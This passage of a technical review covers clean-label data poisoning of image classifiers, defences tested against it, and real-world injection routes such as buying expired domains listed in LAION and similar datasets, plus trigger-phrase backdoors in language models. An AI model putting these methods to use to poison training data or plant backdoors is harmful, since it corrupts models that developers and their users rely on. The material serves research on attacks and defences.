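The researchers estimate that the whole project, including preliminary runs, took about 150,000 GPU-hours on V100 cards. That is nearly 50 times the 3,200 GPU-hours estimated for training the victim models in the main ImageNet experiments of *Witches' Brew*, although the two groups used different hardware.

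Training a network took 14 to 16 hours and computing the poisons took 2 to 8, probably measured as elapsed time on several cards running in parallel. The published results needed a little over 200 victim runs of 100 epochs and a few of 800, which would total only about 4,000 hours at the stated speed. Preliminary runs presumably account for part of the remaining difference.

Computing the poisons is still the smaller part of the work, as it was in 2020, so the most informative missing experiment would add fairly little to a project of this size. It would need ten training runs of about 15 hours, using ten photographs with 640 poisons each and one DeiT-small victim per photograph. The results would show whether the attack fails on transformers or just needs more poisons.

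### Other tests on transformers

The most detailed of the other tests is in Peery's (2023) University of Oregon undergraduate thesis, *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*. Peery ran *Witches' Brew* against DeiT-Ti, a smaller version of the same transformer. The victim model was fine-tuned from public ImageNet weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a setup that should be easier to attack than training from scratch.

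Peery first used the heavy augmentation recommended for transformers, including Mixup and CutMix, and altered 50 CIFAR-100 images with ε = 32. The attack failed. It succeeded in another run, where the attacker could see the victim's weights partway through training and added the poisons at that point. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and only crops and flips as augmentation, the ordinary attack made all eight victims label a dog as a frog.

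Peery concluded that vision transformers are naturally resistant to poisoning. The comparison does not establish this, because the successful attack used lighter augmentation, a different dataset and ten times as many poisons as the failed one. The failed attack was also a single attempt, and Peery did not run a ResNet under the same conditions.

A later experiment in the thesis better isolates the effect of mixing. The attacker chose 50 CIFAR-10 pictures in one of three ways and altered them, again so that the model would label the dog a frog. The table gives the average adversarial loss after training, where lower is better for the attacker.

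| How the attacker chose the pictures | Without mixing | With Mixup and CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as in *Witches' Brew* | 8.65 | 4.44 |
| Largest gradient of the matching objective | 3.05 | 3.79 |
| Gradients already closest to the target's | 0.20 | 3.13 |

Only the attack with a loss of 0.20 succeeded, and it did so in all three runs. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 82% for "frog", compared with about 4% when the victim used Mixup and CutMix. The plain attack failed with or without mixing, so it shows little about mixing as a defence. These results come from one photograph and two or three victims per setting, but the effect is in the same direction as in Data Taggants.

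They also show how much an attacker can gain by altering the 50 pictures whose gradients already point in the direction the attacker wants, instead of 50 random ones. Bouaziz and colleagues did not select pictures this way in the photograph comparison, so their 0% may understate what gradient matching can do.

Peery also tried changing only some of the patches that the transformer divides each picture into. With 500 poisons and randomly chosen pictures, the dog-to-frog attack usually worked when three-quarters of each picture could change and failed when only half could. With better-chosen pictures, half was often enough.

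Other work covers transformers but not this form of attack. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) found that a tiny vision transformer was vulnerable to an availability attack, which lowers overall accuracy, but the researchers did not try larger models and datasets because of the computation required. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) applies the taggant method to sound recordings. It alters 1% of the data, ten times the share used on ImageNet, and its secret inputs are again unlike anything in the dataset. Xu and colleagues ran their classification tests on ResNet and VGG, which are both convolutional networks.

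## Detecting or neutralising the poisons

Strong augmentation weakens gradient matching, but victims use it mainly to make their networks more accurate. A victim who suspects an attack can also search the training set for poisons, clean every image or change the training algorithm. Researchers have tested such defences almost entirely on CIFAR-10. Apart from tests of augmentation, the only published tests on full ImageNet seem to be of detectors, which failed.

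Victims do not know whether anyone has attacked them, so they have to accept a defence's drawbacks in every training run. A defence that lowers ImageNet accuracy by two percentage points causes about 1,000 more errors on the 50,000 validation images, while a successful targeted attack causes one.

### Why outlier searches miss the poisons

Geiping and colleagues tested filtering on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16 and a budget of 4%, or 2,000 poisons. Judging by their counts, they filtered only the poisoned class of 5,000 images. A real victim could not have known in advance which class that was. The table shows averages over six attacks.

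| Most unusual images discarded | Poisons among them | Poisons expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (10% of the class) | 248 | 200 |
| 1,000 (20% of the class) | 467 | 400 |

The filter did slightly better than chance, but even the larger cut left 1,533 poisons in the data, three times as many as in the usual 1% attack.

Many filters look for traces of feature collision. Deep k-NN, for example, flags an image when its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. This can catch a poison frog, which is labelled "frog" but lies among airplanes. A gradient-matching poison can stay among images of its own class, because the attack controls the direction of the image's gradient rather than its position in feature space. Geiping and colleagues measured how far CIFAR-10 poisons were from the centre of their class and from the target, and found distances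 similar to those of clean images.

Bouaziz and colleagues ran three poisoning detectors on full ImageNet with their 1,281 taggants, the poisons that mark a dataset:

| Detector, on ImageNet | Share of taggants flagged | Share of all images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | 12.7% | 10.8% |
| Deep k-NN | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| Activation Clustering | 48.7% | 51.2% |

Only spectral clustering beat chance. A victim who followed its advice would delete about 138,000 pictures to remove about 163 taggants.

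Bouaziz and colleagues also tried two general outlier searches under conditions that favoured the defender, who had a network trained on the clean dataset and knew which classes contained taggants. A nearest-neighbour search had a detection rate below 1.1% among the 1,000 most unusual pictures. DBSCAN, a clustering method that treats isolated points as outliers, did worse than random guessing. Some of its clusters contained many taggants, which suggests that the poisons resemble one another and so do not look isolated. The researchers suggest that a victim with enough time could inspect clusters by eye, but they did not test this.

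Activation Clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one, on the assumption that poisons are a minority. But a single-target attack on ImageNet can alter half or more of a class, which leaves no clean majority to compare the poisons with.

People do not reliably spot the poisons either. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the best protection is to secure the whole data pipeline.

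### Training with noise

Instead of looking for poisons, a victim can limit how much any image affects the weights. The usual method is differentially private training, or DP-SGD, which researchers designed to stop networks from revealing their training data. It shortens long gradients (clipping) and adds random noise to every step. In the version that Geiping and colleagues tested, a training step is

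$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\left(g_k\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_k\|}\Big)+\sigma z_k\right)$$

Here gₖ is the gradient of the batch, C is the maximum length allowed, zₖ is fresh random noise and σ sets its strength. They kept C at 1 and raised σ. Only strong noise stops the attack, probably because random changes partly cancel out over thousands of steps, while the effect of the poisons adds up. Strong noise also hides much of what the network should learn from clean images.

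On CIFAR-10, using private training to reduce the success rate of an attack with a 1% budget and ε = 16 below 15% lowered accuracy by over 20 points. Geiping and colleagues did not try this on ImageNet, where they expect it to be even harder.

The experiment lacks the usual formal privacy guarantee because Geiping and colleagues clipped only the average gradient of each batch, which a single image could in principle change completely. Standard DP-SGD clips each image's gradient separately to a maximum norm C, so one image in a batch of 128 can contribute at most C/128 to the average.

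In other CIFAR-10 tests, the loss of accuracy was smaller but still large. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) used DP-SGD to reduce the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2%, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.7%. They trained for 200 epochs with ε = 8.

An attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it. Geiping and colleagues applied the same clipping and noise to the poisons' gradient while computing the poisons, drawing new noise at every step. They call this a good baseline counter-attack, but show its success only in a chart. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that DP-SGD made the attack harder by forcing the attacker to use more poisons, but did not rule it out.

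### Newer defences, mostly on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues argue that only a few poisons are responsible for an attack's success. In a set of 500 CIFAR-10 poisons for training from scratch, they found that about 40 were enough, and that the attack failed without them. Few images can match the target's gradient when the attacker may change them only slightly. The gradients of those that do are unlike those of their own class, and also differ from one another because each poison starts from a different image.

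Their defence, EPIC, looks for such images during training. After a warm-up period, it picks representative images in each class and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then deletes any representative with no other images assigned to it, and repeats the process every few epochs. In tests on CIFAR-10, EPIC added little to the training time. Adversarial poisoning, an older defence in which victims create their own poisons during training to teach the network to resist them, took about eight times as long as ordinary training in the same tests.

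Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, add noise to the images instead of the gradients. A poison depends on fine detail, so small random changes to its pixels can spoil the match with the target's gradient. To protect accuracy, their defence, FRIENDS, first searches for the largest change ηᵢ to each image that hardly affects the network's output:

$$\eta_i=\arg\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le 16}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x_i+\eta,\theta)\,\big\|\,F(x_i,\theta)\big)-\lambda\|\eta\|_2$$

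The first term measures how much the predicted probabilities change, and the second rewards larger noise. The victim adds this fixed "friendly" noise to the image, along with new random noise at every training step.

The friendly noise may be unnecessary. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, plain uniform noise of up to 32 levels reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 0%, as did the combined defence, and accuracy was nearly the same (91.6% with plain noise and 91.5% with the combined defence).

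Purification tries to remove the perturbations before training. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, train a model that gives natural-looking images a low energy E, then move every training image towards lower energy in small, noisy steps:

$$x\leftarrow x-h\,\nabla_xE(x)+\sqrt{2h}\,z$$

where h is the step size and z is random noise. After about 150 steps on images poisoned with ε = 8, the result was closer to the clean original than to the poison. They also tried a diffusion model, which adds some noise to an image and then removes it. Their tests extended to TinyImageNet, where gradient matching used a budget of 0.25%.

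Each of those 150 steps requires a gradient for every image. On ImageNet, with an energy model as large as the classifier, purification would take about as much computation as 150 epochs of training, nearly four times the victim's 40 epochs. In *PUREVQ-GAN*, Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), a partly overlapping team, describe a faster method that needs a single pass, though they tested it only on CIFAR-10. It divides an image into an 8 × 8 grid, replaces the description of each cell with the nearest of 512 learned patterns, and rebuilds the image from them. The patterns can represent ordinary content but not the exact perturbation.

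SAGE, the 2026 cleaning method, starts from a few images that an expert has verified. In the CIFAR-10 tests, these were two clean images from each class and two poisons. A network trained on a different dataset compares every other image i with these 22 and estimates the probability that it is a poison:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_{ij})\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_{ij})}$$

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of images i and j, and gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image. The learned number τ controls how much the closest matches count. The victim deletes any image with a score of at least 0.5.

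At ε = 16, this method removed 480 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons and 417 clean images. Feature space therefore contains information about the poisons, at least on CIFAR-10. These poisons resemble known poisons in that space, although they do not stand out as unusual. This is consistent with taggants forming clusters on ImageNet.

The success and accuracy figures in the next table are for gradient matching against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Attack settings and training times differ between teams, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. The last column gives the largest dataset used in the tests described here.

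| Defence | Tested by | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Yang and colleagues | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% | TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope only |
| Adversarial poisoning | Yang and colleagues | 25% → 1% | 92.5% → 90.7% | TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope only |
| FRIENDS | Liu and colleagues | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.5% | CIFAR-10 |
| PureGen, energy model | Branch and colleagues | 44% → 1% | 94.8% → 93.0% | TinyImageNet |
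| PureVQ-GAN | Branch and colleagues | 44% → 0% | 94.8% → 92.8% | CIFAR-10 |
| SAGE | *SAGE* | 95% → 5% | 94.9% → 89.9% | TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope only |

These defences reduce accuracy by roughly two to five points, much less than DP-SGD does. Even JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, reduced the attack success rate from 44% to 0% in tests by Branch and colleagues, though accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.0%. Some of the 0% success rates come from tests with few attacks. FRIENDS stopped all 20 attacks in its test, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 17%.

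### Conflicting results

Tests of the same defence sometimes give different results. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that Deep k-NN reduced the success rate of gradient matching only from 25% to 21%. Liu and colleagues found a success rate of 75% with and without it. But in the SAGE tests at ε = 16, it reduced the rate from 95% to 10%, although it removed only 39 of the 500 poisons.

Accuracy in that last test also fell, from 94.9% to 90.1%, after Deep k-NN deleted 225 of 50,000 images. Deleting so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so something else about the training probably differed between the defended and undefended networks, and it may also have weakened the attack. If so, part of SAGE's improvement has the same cause. Retraining the undefended networks under the same conditions as the defended ones would show whether this is the case.

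EPIC's results are also hard to reconcile with its explanation. In the SAGE tests on gradient matching, EPIC deleted about 40% of CIFAR-10 but only 12% of the poisons, far fewer than random deletion would have removed. Yet the attack succeeded only 5% to 10% of the time. EPIC may have found the few poisons that matter, or the attack may have failed for another reason.

On TinyImageNet, Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 40% to 0% over ten attacks, but accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.5%. In the SAGE tests, EPIC left the success rate at 30% over 20 attacks and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%. SAGE reduced the success rate to 10% without lowering accuracy, but found only about half of the poisons. Neither test used gradient matching.

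### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results are for an attacker who ignores the defence, but gradient matching did much better against Mixup when the attacker prepared for it.

Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence, but only with the Sleeper Agent backdoor on CIFAR-10. FRIENDS reduced the backdoor's success rate from 83% to 22%. When the attacker added similar noise while computing the poisons, the success rate against FRIENDS was 31%. The margins of error, about nine points on each rate, are too wide to show whether adapting helped. Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptation fails because an attacker cannot prepare for every possible pattern of noise, but an attacker does not need to if the poisons work on average.

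Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade EPIC by giving the effective poisons similar gradients, so that none is isolated. The attacker could try to evade SAGE by making the poisons less alike, but this might weaken them. Neither team tested these ideas. Branch and colleagues did not test their purifier against poisons designed to survive it.

SAGE also depends on finding the first two poisons. At the 0.05% budget of the original ImageNet attack, an inspector would have to check about 4,000 random pictures to find two. If inspectors miss 86% of the poisons they see, the number rises to nearly 29,000. Two clean examples from every class would add 2,000 verified pictures.

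### The price of a guarantee

Certified defences aim to resist any attack with a limited number of poisons, including one designed with the defence in mind. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, splits the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each and lets the networks vote. If an alteration cannot move an image to another part, each poison affects only one network. That network can take a vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, so the result is safe from r poisons whenever

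$$n_1-n_2>2r$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the two leading classes.

The condition is very hard to meet at the poison budgets used on ImageNet. To guarantee an answer against 640 poisons, the victim would need at least 1,281 networks, even if they all agreed, and each would train on about 1,000 pictures, or one per class. Against 50 poisons, the smallest number with which guided diffusion succeeded, 101 networks could be enough, but each would have only about 13 pictures per class. Fewer networks might stop gradient matching in practice, but without the guarantee.

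## Getting poisoned images into a large dataset

In all the attack and defence experiments described so far, researchers put the poisons into the training set by editing their own copy of ImageNet or CIFAR-10. A real attacker cannot edit the victim's copy, so the poisons have to arrive with the data the victim collects or downloads.

Outsiders have very little opportunity to add images to ImageNet. Its challenge training set is a fixed collection of files, so a photograph posted online today cannot get in. An outsider could have contributed images only while the builders were gathering them from search engines, but the ImageNet attack used a surrogate trained on the finished dataset, which did not exist then. Someone who distributes an altered copy of ImageNet could still poison it, but they could also change the labels and would hardly need clean-label poisons.

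The ImageNet experiments are therefore more informative about new datasets built in a similar way, such as a company's collection of web photographs labeled by paid workers. The attacker would still have to supply a large part of one class, which was about half in the original ImageNet attack.

To check how much of a class one source might supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied 5 (for "frog") to 14 (for "dog") of the results, and the five largest together supplied 20 to 36. They point out that even an attacker who controlled 10% of one ImageNet class would control only 0.01% of the dataset, or about 128 pictures. Ordinary gradient matching seldom succeeded on ImageNet with so few poisons, although starting from generated pictures helped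 a lot.

The search covered only very common subjects. A single website may well dominate the results for some of ImageNet's rarer classes, and an attacker could also spread pictures across several sites.

### Datasets made of links

Poisoned images are easier to get into many larger datasets because their makers publish a list of web addresses instead of the pictures. Each address comes with a caption or a name, and every user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied ten such datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023; conference version 2024) and found that some of the listed domains had expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can choose which pictures later users download from it, but the captions in the list stay the same.

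The table shows eight of the ten datasets. The shares in the fifth column are minimums, and the last column gives the corresponding number of pictures.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
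| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

Controlling 0.01% of any of these datasets cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and enough of its domains had expired by the day it was released that $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

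The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain is sold. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, logged the requests and answered each one with an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none. The one suspicious domain in CC-3M belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

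To test whether the poisons would work, they then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The original images had captions that mentioned the adversarial class and were on domains for sale within a $1,000 budget. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this copy classified the target image as the adversarial class in 60% of cases. The test covered ten ImageNet classes and one trained model, so if each class had one target, 60% means six successes in ten. In a second test with 1,000 poisons, a filter for unsafe images wrongly flagged the target more than 90% of the time.

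### How the maintainers responded

Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested adding a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, now come with hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. However, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper have no hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but nearly all third-party download programs ignored them.

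Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, for instance because a website had resized them. A user who kept only images with matching hashes would lose two-thirds of the dataset.

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could design images to pass a perceptual hash check. A clean-label poison with ε = 8 might pass without being designed to, since it looks almost the same as the original.

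The paper also estimates that malicious edits could have entered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in the snapshots that developers use for training, even if editors soon reverted them. Bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

### Captions instead of class labels

CLIP and similar models learn from pictures with captions that people have written freely, so there is no fixed list of classes. One network, f, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another, g, does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. To classify a picture x, a user writes a short description tᵢ for each class, such as "a photo of a Labrador", and picks the closest one:

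$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_i\ \langle f(x),\,g(t_i)\rangle$$

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that very few poisons are enough to attack such a model. They paired the target image with captions about the adversarial class and added these pairs to the training data. With three poisons among the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC-3M), the attack succeeded 40% of the time. With 15 poisons among 15 million pairs from the YFCC dataset, it succeeded 20% of the time. The model classified the image into one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, so neither result can be due to chance.

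The attack on ImageNet used far more poisons for one photograph, probably mainly because it had to be clean-label. Nobody reviews the captions in a web collection, and many describe their pictures badly, so the attacker can use the target photograph itself with a false caption. In the Data Taggants tests, too, mislabelled copies of the target worked much better than clean-label poisons.

Free captions also remove the one-class limit on the number of poisons and let the attacker describe the same wrong object in many ways. A CLIP model, unlike an ordinary classifier, can fit a false pair by changing how it represents either the picture or the caption, and only the first change helps the attacker. Carlini and Terzis argue that pairing one picture with many different captions makes changing the picture's representation the simpler solution.

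The more recent *ToxicTextCLIP* attack (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) generates captions whose background details also suit the adversarial class. A caption about a refrigerator, for example, might mention a kitchen. With 35 captions for each of 24 target images, the attack succeeded on 23 targets when the model trained on a million image-caption pairs from CC-3M, and on 22 with a million from YFCC. An earlier method succeeded on 15 and 16 respectively. Three defences designed for such models reduced the new attack's success rate to between 54% and 83%.

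These models, however, classified clean pictures poorly, with accuracy of about 32% for CC-3M and 9% for YFCC, which may have made them easier to poison. Yao and colleagues also tried poisoning the pictures with MetaPoison, which succeeded 27% of the time. They describe that test briefly, so it is hard to compare with the others, but it fits the view that altered pictures are much less effective than false captions.

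### Does the share or the number of poisons matter?

Larger datasets are safer if an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, because that takes more poisoned images. If a fixed number is enough, size doesn't protect a dataset, and it may be easier to get poisoned images into a larger one because it draws on more sources.

Carlini and Terzis's results for single target images do not fit either rule well. They poisoned the same share of both datasets, 3 images in 3 million and 15 in 15 million, but the attack succeeded half as often on the larger one, even though it contained five times as many poisons. The datasets also differ in content. Yao and colleagues likewise needed more poisons for their trigger attacks on YFCC, which they attributed to its noisier captions.

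Carlini and Terzis ran a cleaner test with a visible trigger patch. They kept the number of poisoned images fixed and trained on between 50,000 and 3 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, with eight models for each setting. They measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the model found different pictures with the patch, which varies less between runs than the success rate. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong at every dataset size, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong with up to a million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. The minimum number of poisoned images needed seems to rise with the size of the dataset, but much less than proportionally.

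Other researchers have kept the poisons' share of the data fixed while increasing their number. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch with a clean-label backdoor whose poisons contain a small patch and always made up 1% of the data. The attack succeeded 4% of the time with 200 poisons among 20,000 images, and 92% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Success rose even though the share stayed constant, but the extra clean data may have contributed by producing better networks. Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with captions, where success rose quickly with the number of poisons and then levelled off.

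The number of poisoned images needed varies by attack. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies public models with several kinds of trigger and excludes poisoning rates below 1% because such attacks generally fail. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, while 300 were enough for a simple patch trigger in a dataset of 3 million captioned pictures.

Gradient matching did better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation bound, although the poisons made up a much smaller share of the data. But they made up a much larger share of their own class, which may have mattered more.

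The best-known evidence that the number of poisons needed stays fixed as the dataset grows comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). The poisons were documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, meant to make the trained model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisons but succeeded at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In a fine-tuning test on a single model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference. Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow range of backdoors and that more complex behaviour may take more data.

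A later survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), presents the result as a finding about data poisoning in general, though it cites only this language-model experiment. Even in language models, the result does not extend to damage to overall performance. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that performance on clean text gets steadily worse as the poisoned share of the training data grows.

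### Why triggers may be a special case

A rough calculation shows when extra clean data should weaken an attack. Suppose the victim trains for E epochs with step size α and batches of B images, on P poisons and N − P clean images. Each image appears once per epoch and contributes 1/B of its batch's gradient. If an average poison pushes the network towards the attacker's goal with strength p, and an average clean image pushes it away with strength c, the total push is

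$$\text{push}\approx\frac{\alpha E}{B}\big[P\,p-(N-P)\,c\big]$$

The first term does not depend on N. A larger dataset spreads the poisons over more batches, but it also adds training steps, so each poison still appears E times. Clean data weakens the attack only through the second term. (The formula ignores how the gradients change during training.)

For a trigger, c should be close to zero, because ordinary data never contains the trigger and so never trains the model to respond to it differently. *TraceGuard* (2026) makes a related point about captioned pictures, that poisons concentrate their influence on one behaviour while clean pairs spread theirs over many concepts. The weaker backdoor with 75 poisons suggests that c is not exactly zero even for triggers.

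An attack on a target photograph has to overcome much more clean data. A photograph of an otter resembles hundreds of correctly labelled otter photographs, and a larger dataset will probably contain more of them. Clean-label poisons also have a smaller p than the openly false examples they imitate. The documents used by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, contain the exact behaviour the attacker wants.

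By this reasoning, the kind of data added should matter more than the amount. Extra pictures of trucks and teapots should hardly affect an attack on the otter, while extra pictures of otters and unaltered Labradors should weaken it. No image experiment from 2026 seems to have tested this by adding clean data while keeping the number of clean-label poisons fixed. Researchers could do so on ImageNet by keeping the original attack's 640 poisons and varying first the number of other classes, then the number of clean otter and Labrador images.
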